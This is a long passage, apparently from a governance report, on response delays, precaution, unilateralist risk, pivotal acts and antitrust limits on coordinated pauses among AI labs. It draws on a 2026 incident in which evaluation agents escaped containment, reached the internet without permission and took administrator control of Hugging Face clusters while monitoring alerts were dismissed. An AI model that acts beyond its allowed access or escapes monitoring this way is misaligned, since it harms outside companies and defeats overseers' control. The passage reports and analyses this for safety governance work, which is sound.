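Compute data are most useful for deciding where to look. In the earlier example, an alarm with a 30 percent false positive rate was right 12 percent of the time, which was too low to justify intervening. Suppose the leader asked an embedded evaluator to inspect each flagged rival, and the evaluator caught 80 percent of cheats and wrongly accused 10 percent of honest labs. Among 1,000 rivals, the alarm would lead to 325 inspections. The evaluator would confirm 32 of the 40 real cases and wrongly accuse about 28 of the 285 honest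 labs, so a confirmed alarm would be right about 53 percent of the time, well above the 17 percent needed to justify intervening.

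## How quickly must a leader respond?

The delay between a rival starting to behave dangerously and the leader's response taking effect has four stages. *Detection* ends when somebody notices the problem, *attribution* when they know which lab is responsible, *decision* when the leader chooses what to do, and *effect* when the response changes how labs behave. The first two stages make up the monitoring lag in the models of secret racing, and the last two make up the *response time*.

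### How long each stage took in 2026

On 16 July, five days after the attack on Hugging Face began, a rival lab could learn that it had happened, but the lab could not learn whose agents had carried it out until 21 July.

Attribution could easily have taken longer. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

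According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet on 8 July. But an internal team had already seen agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Some of the delay therefore came from people not acting on warnings they had seen, rather than from slow detection.

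Each lab stopped its own work quickly once it was convinced it had a problem. OpenAI began containing its agents on 20 July, the day it learned what they had done. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, so it went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July, found signs of the problem, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day.

Changing other labs' conduct took much longer. In the right-hand column of the table, Amodei's September essay counts as the decision and OpenAI's programme of embedded evaluators counts as the first effect.

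| Stage | OpenAI correcting its own models | Labs responding to another lab's accident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 days (8 to 19 July) | 5 days (11 to 16 July) |
| Attribution | 1 day (to 20 July) | 5 days (to 21 July) |
| Decision | Same day | 53 days (to 12 September) |
| Effect | Same day, for the first containment | 65 days (to 16 November) |
| Total | 12 days | 128 days, or 4.2 months |

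The last two figures in that column are rough. OpenAI had already let outside researchers examine its monitoring in the summer, so it might have started the programme without Amodei's essay. Evaluators also do not slow a lab down, so a response that changes the pace of development would probably take longer than 128 days. Still, detection and attribution took only 10 of the 128 days, so better monitoring would have saved little time unless the labs had also decided and acted faster.

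### A simple model of late correction

Whether four months is too slow depends on how fast the problem grows. Let x(t) be the size of a disturbance at time t, meaning how far labs have departed from safe conduct. A simple equation for a leader that corrects it late is

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the disturbance changes. Without intervention, the disturbance grows at rate a because each lab's unsafe step provokes others. The leader counteracts it with strength k, but responds to the size of the disturbance at time τ earlier.

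The correction works only under two conditions. The push must be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed a, and the delay must satisfy

τ < arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²).

At the limit, the disturbance swings back and forth with frequency ω, without growing or shrinking. The equation then requires a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(k² − a²), and the first condition also gives ωτ = arccos(a/k). Dividing ωτ by ω gives the limit, τ = arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²). Mathematicians call the equation for the disturbance the Hayes equation, and Hale and Verduyn Lunel's *Introduction to Functional Differential Equations* (1993) is a standard textbook on equations of this kind.

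The limit is at most 1/a, which is about 1.44 times the disturbance's doubling time. If the disturbance doubles every four months, no correction of this kind works when the delay is longer than about 5.8 months.

| Strength of the response | Longest delay at which it works | Time to halve the disturbance if there were no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above a | 5.8 months | Extremely long |
| 1.5a | 4.3 months | 8 months |
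| 2a | 3.5 months | 4 months |
| 4a | 2.0 months | 1.3 months |

The more strongly a leader responds, the less delay it can tolerate, because a delayed response overshoots. Suppose the leader has just pushed labs back to the level of caution the danger requires. Its information is out of date and still shows labs behaving badly, so it keeps pushing and makes them too cautious. When the leader learns this, it relaxes, again for too long, and labs return to unsafe conduct. Each overshoot is smaller than the last if the push is weak, but larger if the push is strong enough.

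With a delay of 128 days, the leader's response would have to be between 1 and about 1.6 times as strong as the disturbance's growth. A weaker response would not stop the disturbance, and a stronger one would make it swing more and more widely. If the disturbance doubled faster than every 2.9 months, no response would work, however strong. With a delay of 12 days, the response could be more than 20 times as strong as the growth without causing these swings.

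However, some dangers grow much faster than a race between labs. According to Willison, the agents went from first gaining access to Hugging Face's systems to having administrator control of several computer clusters in under 13 hours. Twelve days would be quick enough to correct a race that builds over months, but it was far too slow against that attack.

The model is only an illustration. Nobody has measured a or k for AI labs, and a real leader would change the strength of its response as it learned. In the equation, excessive caution also feeds on itself in the same way as recklessness, which is unlikely when labs make money by moving fast.

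### Enforcement that arrives late

Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies a related problem, in which an authority punishes rule-breakers using old information. The agents in the model gain from breaking the rules unless the authority punishes them. The more rule-breaking the authority sees, the more likely it is to punish. Without a delay, the share of rule-breakers settles at a level where the expected punishment cancels the gain.

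Near that level, a small deviation u follows the equation u′(t) = −b·u(t − Δ), where Δ is the authority's delay. This is the leader's equation with a set to zero, so the deviation does not grow unless the late correction makes it grow. The level is stable as long as bΔ is less than π/2. The critical delay is therefore

Δ_c = π / (2b), with b = C·x\*(1 − x\*)·p′(x\*).

Here C is the size of the punishment, x\* is the settled share of rule-breakers, and p′(x\*) is how sharply the chance of punishment rises with that share. In Itkin's worked example, the critical delay is about 0.47 units of time. Doubling the sharpness of the authority's response would reduce it to about 0.25, by the same formula. Past the critical delay, the share of rule-breakers swings up and down within limits.

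Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six communities, running each version 50 times for 500 steps. The agents followed one of three decision rules. Fixed agents ignored the authority. Reactive agents looked only at the latest alarm level, which was out of date, and broke the rules whenever it was low. Learning agents kept a running estimate of what each action had earned them, including past punishments. The table gives the share of unstable runs, in which rule-breakers exceeded 40 percent of the population at some point in the second half.

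| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents caused the worst swings because they took advantage of every quiet period before the punishment arrived. Learning agents remembered earlier punishments and were slower to exploit the next quiet period. The result for fixed agents is true almost by design, because agents that ignore the alarm cannot respond to its delay. In a separate set of runs with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of unstable runs rose from 16 percent when the authority responded most gradually to 64 percent when it responded most sharply.

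The exact percentages depend on Itkin's threshold for instability. Raising it from 40 to 50 percent of the population lowers the figure for reactive agents at a delay of 20 from 96 to 64 percent, but the order of the three groups stays the same. Itkin also acknowledges that delay does not always cause instability, citing earlier work by Iijima on a class of models in which delay makes no difference.

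Only part of this applies to AI labs. Itkin's authority stands outside the population and can punish everyone in it, whereas a leading lab is one of the competitors and usually cannot punish anyone. Frontier labs are also few, and they can talk to one another and plan ahead. The finding about memory concerns the agents facing punishment, so it suggests that followers who exploit every lapse in the leader's attention are more dangerous than followers with long memories. It does not show that a leader with a long memory would do better. When Itkin tested an authority that learned from experience, unstable runs fell from 32 to 20 percent, but with 50 runs the difference could be due to chance.

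If information is late, a response that grows gradually with the problem is safer than one that jumps from nothing to full strength. This finding about sharpness is the most important one for a leader, because the leader's equation leads to the same conclusion in a different way.

### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

A leader can respond sooner by acting before it has good evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should sometimes do this. In a system whose parts are closely connected, one failure can spread to others, so the harm from waiting tends to multiply, while the burden of acting early, such as requiring extra safeguards after the first worrying test results, often only adds up. The paper compares this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows how bad the disease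 is, because by the time the evidence is complete, the disease may have spread too far for closures to help.

Critics of precaution reply that it gives up the benefits of a new technology to avoid risks that may not exist. Kolt and colleagues accept that the argument for precaution depends on the case. It is strongest for harms that spread quickly through connected systems, such as those caused by the failure of an AI model that controls a water or power network, and weaker for harms that stay in one place.

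The assumption about losses is doubtful for a lab that acts against a rival. An unnecessary safeguard wastes some money, but wrongly accusing a rival of cheating could end an agreement and start the race that the leader wanted to prevent. Those losses multiply too.

Waiting also has what economists call *option value*, because a leader that has not yet taken an irreversible step can still take it later, with better information. This value is greater when the response is harder to undo and when the leader will soon know more.

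Suppose a leader has an alarm with a 30 percent chance of being right. If it is right, the damage will be 20 units if the leader acts now, and will double every four months the leader waits. Pausing a project stops the growth in damage but does 1 unit of harm a month, and the leader can end the pause as soon as the alarm proves false. Abandoning an agreement with the other labs also stops the growth, but does 5 units of harm because the labs will not trust one another again. For simplicity, the harm from either response counts only if the alarm is false.

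| Response | Time until the leader knows the truth | Expected extra damage from waiting | Expected waste from acting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 month | 1.1 | 0.7 | Act |
| Abandon the agreement | 1 month | 1.1 | 3.5 | Wait |
| Abandon the agreement | 8 months | 18 | 3.5 | Act |

The first two rows have the same evidence and the same danger, but the leader should act if it can undo the response and wait if it cannot. In the third row, confirming the alarm would take so long that even an irreversible step is worthwhile. A leader in that position should first look for a milder step or a faster way to check the alarm.

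The damage can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once outsiders have copied it. That is a reason to act earlier, since a lab can later end a pause.

OpenAI's experience before the attack shows that a reversible step can cause little delay. On 5 July the company took offline the software its agents had broken into, and it resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. If the staff on call had halted the evaluation for a similar period on 27 June and the alarm had proved false, they would have lost about two days. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

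A lab may also undo a reversible step too soon, because it can fix the problems it can see without finding their cause. The agents found a new way onto the internet on 8 July, one day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about, but it says the leaders in charge of detecting incidents did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating with one another.

### Deciding in advance

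The decision stage took 53 of the 128 days, and a lab can shorten it by deciding beforehand what it will do. OpenAI has done this for its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

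If it works as planned, this system would cut the time for detection and decision from 12 days to about an hour. Under the new rule, staff doubts would also be enough to stop an evaluation if the alert were serious enough. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watches. The system covers only OpenAI's own models.

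A lab can make its advance decisions less drastic by arranging them in steps. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes *circuit breakers* for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The name comes from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too fast. A small anomaly would lead to higher fees or a speed limit for particular agents, and a serious one would halt all non-essential activity. People would then investigate, and trading would resume once they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

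A leading lab could adapt Tomašev and colleagues' proposal to its rivals. It might first ask an embedded evaluator to check a suspicious sign, then delay one of its own releases, and then offer a joint slowdown. The early steps do little harm if the alarm is false, and they give the lab time to find out whether it is true. This combines the speed that Kolt and colleagues want with the gradual response needed when information arrives late. However, Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and their market operator could halt any agent in the market, whereas a lab can halt only itself.

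A *cooling-off period* is a minimum wait between interventions. Without one, a leader might see no improvement, conclude that its first intervention had failed, and add a second before the first had taken effect. The combined response would then be stronger than the leader intended, which is dangerous because of the delay. The wait should be at least as long as an intervention needs to take effect plus the time the leader needs to learn of the effect. Using the dates from 2026, that is 65 days plus 10, or about two and a half months.

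Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a regulator of AI companies that had to wait between interventions. The rule-based version of the regulator had to wait three months before asking for another voluntary commitment, eight months before ordering another audit, and ten months before imposing another sanction. It could start an emergency investigation at any time after a critical incident. Dave and colleagues chose these periods by judgement and did not test whether the waits made the market more stable. The emergency exception is sensible because a rival that knew the leader could not act for two months might use that time to race.

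### Automatic responses that set one another off

If several labs respond automatically, one lab's response can trigger another's. The best-known warning from finance is the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that trading algorithms probably did not cause the crash, but they made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. Traders automate because slower competitors lose money, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the resulting speed leaves people little chance to step in when something goes wrong.

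This can happen without coordination. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how independent agents may all react to the same signal, and how their combined reaction can become a new signal that they all react to again. Labs that read the same news and use the same software could react this way too.

Whether cuts to safety work die out or escalate depends as much on the number of labs as on how strongly each one responds. Suppose that whenever one lab cuts its safety work, every other lab automatically cuts its own by 30 percent as much. With two labs, a first cut of 10 leads to one of 3, then 0.9, and the cuts die out after totalling about 14. With five labs, the first cut leads to four cuts of 3, or 12 in all, and each further round is 20 percent larger than the one before, until the labs have nothing left to cut. The cuts die out among five labs only if each response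 is less than a quarter of the cut that provoked it.

False alarms also become more likely when more labs can trigger a pause. If each of five labs has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm every month, and any alarm makes all five pause, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one needless pause within a year. If two labs had to raise the alarm independently in the same month, the chance would fall to about 24 percent.

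A chain reaction in which labs automatically cut safety work or return to racing is more dangerous than one in which they pause. A needless pause wastes time and may delay tools that defenders need, but the labs can end it once they find the error. Cutting safety work or racing may cause an accident before anyone discovers that the first signal was false. A lab therefore has good reason to let an automated system stop its models within minutes, but to require people to check the evidence before the lab relaxes a safeguard or abandons an agreement because of something a rival appears to have done.

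## What should restrain a leader that intervenes?

A leader that acts quickly on doubtful evidence will sometimes be wrong. Even when it is right, it may gain power over companies that never agreed to obey it. A *restraint rule* is a limit, stated in advance, on when, how and for how long a leader may intervene. Honest labs with good intentions need such rules too, because they can still make mistakes.

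### When one mistaken lab is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are public. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the member with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. This problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, can occur even when everyone in the group means well.

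A single lab can carry out many interventions alone, such as publicly accusing a rival, cutting off a customer or abandoning an agreement, so one lab's mistake is enough to trigger them. Suppose five labs look at the same harmless event, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must act. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. With ten equally careful labs, it would be about 65 percent.

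One remedy is to require several labs to agree before intervening. The table shows what this achieves and how often the labs would then act on a real danger.

| Labs that must agree | Chance of a needless intervention | Chance of acting on a real danger that each lab recognises 70% of the time | The same, if each lab recognises it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.8% | 92% |
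| 2 of 5 | 8% | 97% | 66% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 84% | 32% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 17% | 1% |

Requiring a second lab's agreement prevents four fifths of needless interventions and hardly any useful ones if the danger is easy to recognise. If it is hard to recognise, the labs would miss a third of the real cases. Requiring everyone's consent gives a veto to the least worried lab, which may be the one causing the danger.

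These figures assume that the labs make mistakes independently, but labs that read the same reports and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistake. If their errors always coincided, the chance of a needless intervention would be 10 percent no matter how many labs had to agree.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that the members of a group share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot, each could defer to the group, for example by following the majority, or consider what being the only one in favour implies. Suppose a leader starts with a 20 percent belief that a danger is real, and that labs recognise real dangers 70 percent of the time and raise false alarms 10 percent of the time. The leader's own alarm raises its belief to 64 percent. If another lab has examined the same evidence and disagrees, that belief should fall to 37 percent, and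 if four other labs have examined it and disagree, to about 2 percent.

However, rivals that have not seen the leader's private evidence have not disagreed with it, so the leader learns nothing from their silence. It should show them the evidence or find an outsider who can examine it.

The unilateralist's curse is also a good argument for intervening. Any lab can release a dangerous model alone, so if each of five labs has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the model safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. A leader that prevents the release protects everyone from the most mistaken lab, unless that lab is the leader itself.

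### A single decisive act

The most extreme intervention under discussion is for a leading lab to use its own AI to stop everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for this in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He expects that, as chips and knowledge spread, weaker and weaker groups will be able to build an AI that destroys the world, so a careful lab that builds a safe AI and then does nothing only delays the disaster. He concludes that the first labs with powerful AI must carry out a *pivotal act*, a step large enough to prevent anyone from building unsafe AI. His usual example is destroying all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, although he says a lab should not choose that act.

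The AI researcher Andrew Critch criticised such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thinks the world may well need controls on dangerous AI projects, but doesn't think one lab should impose them by force. A lab that plans to shut down its competitors gives them, and governments, a reason to fear it and race against it. Its own staff may also distrust one another, since whoever controls the AI would control the shutdown. Critch would rather labs helped develop ways to detect dangerous projects and left enforcement to governments and other outside institutions.

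Tan's race model supports Critch's point about fear. In the earlier example, where the system is worth 40, neither player rushes to deploy if whoever finishes second can expect more than about 34 percent of the value. If both expect the winner to disable the loser's project, the loser expects nothing and both rush.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires a lab that can control an AI powerful enough to carry out the pivotal act, and he doubts that any lab will learn how in time. By 2023 he was calling for governments to shut down large training runs under an international agreement. OpenAI's inability to keep its agents inside a test in 2026 gives little reason for more confidence. The unilateralist's curse also applies to the pivotal act, because a single lab could carry it out and nobody could reverse it. Critch's alternative fails if governments refuse to act, but their refusal would not make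 a lab any better at controlling its AI.

### A stabiliser that nobody can remove

A leader could become too powerful without attacking anyone. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence notes that the top labs have been within a few months of one another. If AI made AI research ten times faster, for example, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Police and armed forces might then depend on one company's AI for protection, including protection from that same AI. The company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons.

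An intervention that slows only the leader's rivals widens the gap and makes this outcome more likely. As safeguards, the essay considers laws requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outsider would have to verify that companies meet both requirements.

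The duty to sell conflicts with one of the mildest interventions, withholding a model with strong hacking skills while defenders fix their software. Lawmakers could allow a short exception for this, but a permanent one would let the leader keep its best models private for as long as it could call them dangerous.

The usual reply is that an unstable race may be worse than a powerful stabiliser. The same essay concedes that keeping several companies level leaves each less time for safety work. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said labs might have to pace development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". These warnings are serious, and making them did not help OpenAI's sales, but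 they don't show that one company should have the power to stop the others.

A leader can often reduce racing without gaining power over its rivals, for example through a joint slowdown in which every lab gives something up. Refusing chips to a rival, by contrast, gives the supplier control over that rival. The more an intervention adds to the leader's own power, the stronger the case for letting someone else decide whether it goes ahead.

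### What American competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

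A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to produce less. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might therefore condemn it per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But a lab that tested this could spend years in court.

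The risk of breaking competition law depends on how a pause is arranged. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In all of them, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and work resumes when the models meet safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract with one another, the risk is considerable. If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate competition law.

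In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, each lab needs restraint it can rely on. But Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that could make restraint reliable also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

| Action | Legal risk in the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing software flaws, incident reports and defensive methods | Low | Rivals remain free to compete |
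| Testing models jointly for safety | Usually low | Courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Setting common safety standards | Depends on the details | Standards can exclude competitors |
| Exchanging release dates or development plans | High | Rivals can use the information to compete less |
| Pausing independently | Low | There is no agreement |
| Pausing when a shared auditor says so | Uncertain | One lab's result restricts another's output |
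| Agreeing directly to pause | Very high | The agreement restricts output |
| Refusing alone to supply a rival | Usually low without monopoly power | Companies can generally choose their customers |
| Agreeing with other labs to refuse supply | High | Courts may treat it as a boycott |

Antitrust law also affects monitoring. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats discussions of model capabilities and the pace of innovation as legally riskier than reports of specific threats. Labs would therefore be safer if an evaluator reported only whether each lab was within a limit than if they exchanged internal scores, although agreeing on the limit would still be risky.

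OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival close to building AGI, and to assist it instead, could also raise antitrust problems. The decision to stop competing is lawful if OpenAI makes it alone. But the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that this acceptance could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output.

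A lab that loses such a case can owe three times the harm it caused. If 10 million subscribers each paid $2 a month too much for six months, they would have lost $120 million and could claim $360 million. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit damages to the actual loss for joint research that companies report to the government, and it guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes its protection as partial.

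### Extra duties for a dominant company in Europe

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. Being dominant is legal, but EU courts hold that a dominant company has a *special responsibility* not to damage the competition that remains. They normally presume dominance when a company has at least half the market. No AI lab clearly has that share, so these duties may not apply to any of them yet. Some plans for stabilising the field assume a secure leader, and the duties would apply to that company.

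A dominant company must be especially careful about refusing to supply customers. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a refusal can be an abuse if the customer cannot do without the product, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition from that customer, and the supplier has no objective justification. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the court ruled against a supplier that cut off an existing customer after deciding to compete with it. The decisions on Windsurf and Cursor raise a similar concern, although neither supplier was clearly dominant.

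Safety concerns do not necessarily justify an intervention. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, made it hard for customers to use other companies' nails and argued that those nails were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court ruled that it was not a dominant company's task to eliminate products it considered dangerous. Britain had authorities for that purpose, and Hilti had not asked them to act. A court might reject the same defence from a dominant lab that cut off a careless rival. The lab could defend itself better if it had first reported the danger to a regulator and had acted only because the regulator could not respond in time.

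Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in its discussion of pricing algorithms, that the European Commission can also pursue companies over exchanges of information without proving a formal agreement. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the Commission has recently adopted guidance on how dominant companies exclude competitors, and California will have its own law against monopolisation from 2027.

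### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' statements, and cites no leaked documents. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not claim that the safety concerns are false. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence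 that the companies knew the legal risk, and their decision to proceed as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies reached an agreement. Several executives endorsed an essay, but none promised the others to move at a particular speed. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that in late October the plaintiffs were opposing SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case and go to arbitration. Whatever the outcome, the suit gives lawyers a reason to discourage executives from proposing restraint in public, where outsiders can best judge it.

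American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading labs from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought labs could cooperate on safety under existing law and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, two enforcers from the previous administration, also saw no need for an exemption, according to Mondaq. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

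The companies may also have asked for more than Amodei did. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the leading labs, the investigation concerns how they contain their agents and disclose incidents. It does not appear to be about the proposed slowdown.

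The debate had changed only slightly by mid-November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked unnamed competition experts whether agreements to slow AI development need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public, and preferred regulation.

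Lehane was probably right that labs need no waiver to share tests and reports of threats, but Amodei was right that an agreement on speed is different. Guidance would help with both. The Justice Department can tell a company in a *business review letter* whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but customers and state governments could still sue. A law requiring the pause would protect the labs far better.

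### Rules for the leader

Several authors have proposed limits on coordination between labs, mostly for joint pauses. No one appears to have written a complete set of limits for a leader that intervenes. The table combines the existing proposals and marks anything that is only inferred from the arguments above.

| Rule | Who proposed it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the trigger in advance | Anthropic and Felstead, for joint pauses | Inventing a danger afterwards |
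| Get an outsider's confirmation | Alaga and Schuett, through a shared auditor; Amodei's embedded evaluators could do it | One lab's mistake |
| Use the least intrusive measure first | Tomašev and colleagues, for markets of AI agents; inferred for labs | Needless harm |
| Gain nothing commercially | Inferred, no author | Using safety as a pretext |
| Set a fixed end date | Felstead, for joint pauses; inferred for other measures | Temporary power becoming permanent |
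| Apply the rule to the leader too | Alaga and Schuett, for pauses; inferred for other measures | A double standard |

The rule on commercial gain is the hardest to follow, because a leader almost always benefits when a rival slows down. If a follower earns $10 billion a year and a pause moves 5 percent of its business to the leader, the leader gains $500 million a year from an alarm it may have raised itself. The leader could agree not to approach the follower's customers or launch a competing product during the pause. It could also give away any profit from customers who switched, but the labs would argue about how many had switched because of the pause.

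Ending a pause on a fixed date can conflict with safety. Alaga and Schuett would let labs resume only after meeting a safety threshold, which protects the public but could stop a lab indefinitely. Felstead suggests that a legal exemption for pauses should require them to be transparent, open to review and limited in time. The two ideas can be combined by ending a pause on a set date unless an outsider finds that the fault remains, though this is also an inference.

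A leader should apply the same safety test to every lab with similarly capable models, but it should not require them to copy its organisational structure. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that putting the White House accord into law would mainly burden smaller developers, because the leading labs already have the teams and committees it calls for.

### An invented case

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have contracts with the same auditor, who already works inside both companies. Alder is two months ahead. Under the labs' published agreement, if one lab's agents attack an outside company and the auditor traces the attack to a fault in training, any lab with that fault must stop the affected training for 30 days. Either lab can also demand that both stop for three days while the auditor investigates. The labs obtained a business review letter before signing.

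| Day | What happens | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder traces an attack on a software company to Birch's agents. It warns both companies and asks Birch to stop the agents. | Least intrusive measure first |
| 0 | Birch disputes the evidence. Alder calls the three-day hold, and both labs stop training. | Published trigger, equal application |
| 3 | The auditor confirms that a training fault caused the attack and finds the same fault at Alder. The 30-day pause begins at both labs. | Outside confirmation, equal application |
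| 10 | Alder postpones a product aimed at Birch's customers. | No commercial gain |
| 33 | Birch has repaired the fault and resumes. Alder has not, so the auditor extends its pause by a week. | Fixed end date, with review |
| 40 | Alder resumes, and the auditor publishes an account. | End of the intervention |

Alder raised the alarm and paused for a week longer than Birch, losing about an eighth of its lead. A leader that followed these rules would sometimes lose ground like this, and might regret having published them. But Birch would have little reason to sign a contract if only Birch could lose by it.

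The rules also protect Birch if Alder is wrong. If the auditor had found that someone else carried out the attack, the hold would have ended on day 3. If the rules had not required outside confirmation, Alder could have kept pressing until Birch gave in.

### Where the rules slow a response

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went from first access to administrator control in less than 13 hours, so a leader that had to wait three days for an auditor would have acted far too late. But if a leader could impose a long pause without waiting, it would often do so by mistake. The three-day hold is a compromise between these two risks, and its value depends on how often labs raise false alarms.

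In the earlier example, five labs each have a 10 percent chance of misreading a harmless event. The table shows the training time each lab should expect to lose per harmless event if the auditor wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten.

| Arrangement | When does training stop? | Expected loss per harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab can start a 30-day pause | At once | 12.3 days |
| The auditor must confirm first | After three days | 1.2 days |
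| Any lab can start a three-day hold, which the auditor can extend to 30 days | At once | 2.3 days |

The hold is nearly as fast as acting alone and avoids about four fifths of the waste. A lab losing its lead could still abuse it by raising one alarm after another. If each of the five labs could call only two unconfirmed holds a year, this abuse would waste at most 30 days a year in total. No one has written such a limit either.

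Three days is also optimistic, since the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face needed six days on site. An auditor could be faster only if it already had access and had a narrow question to answer. If the auditor missed a real danger, the hold on training would end anyway.

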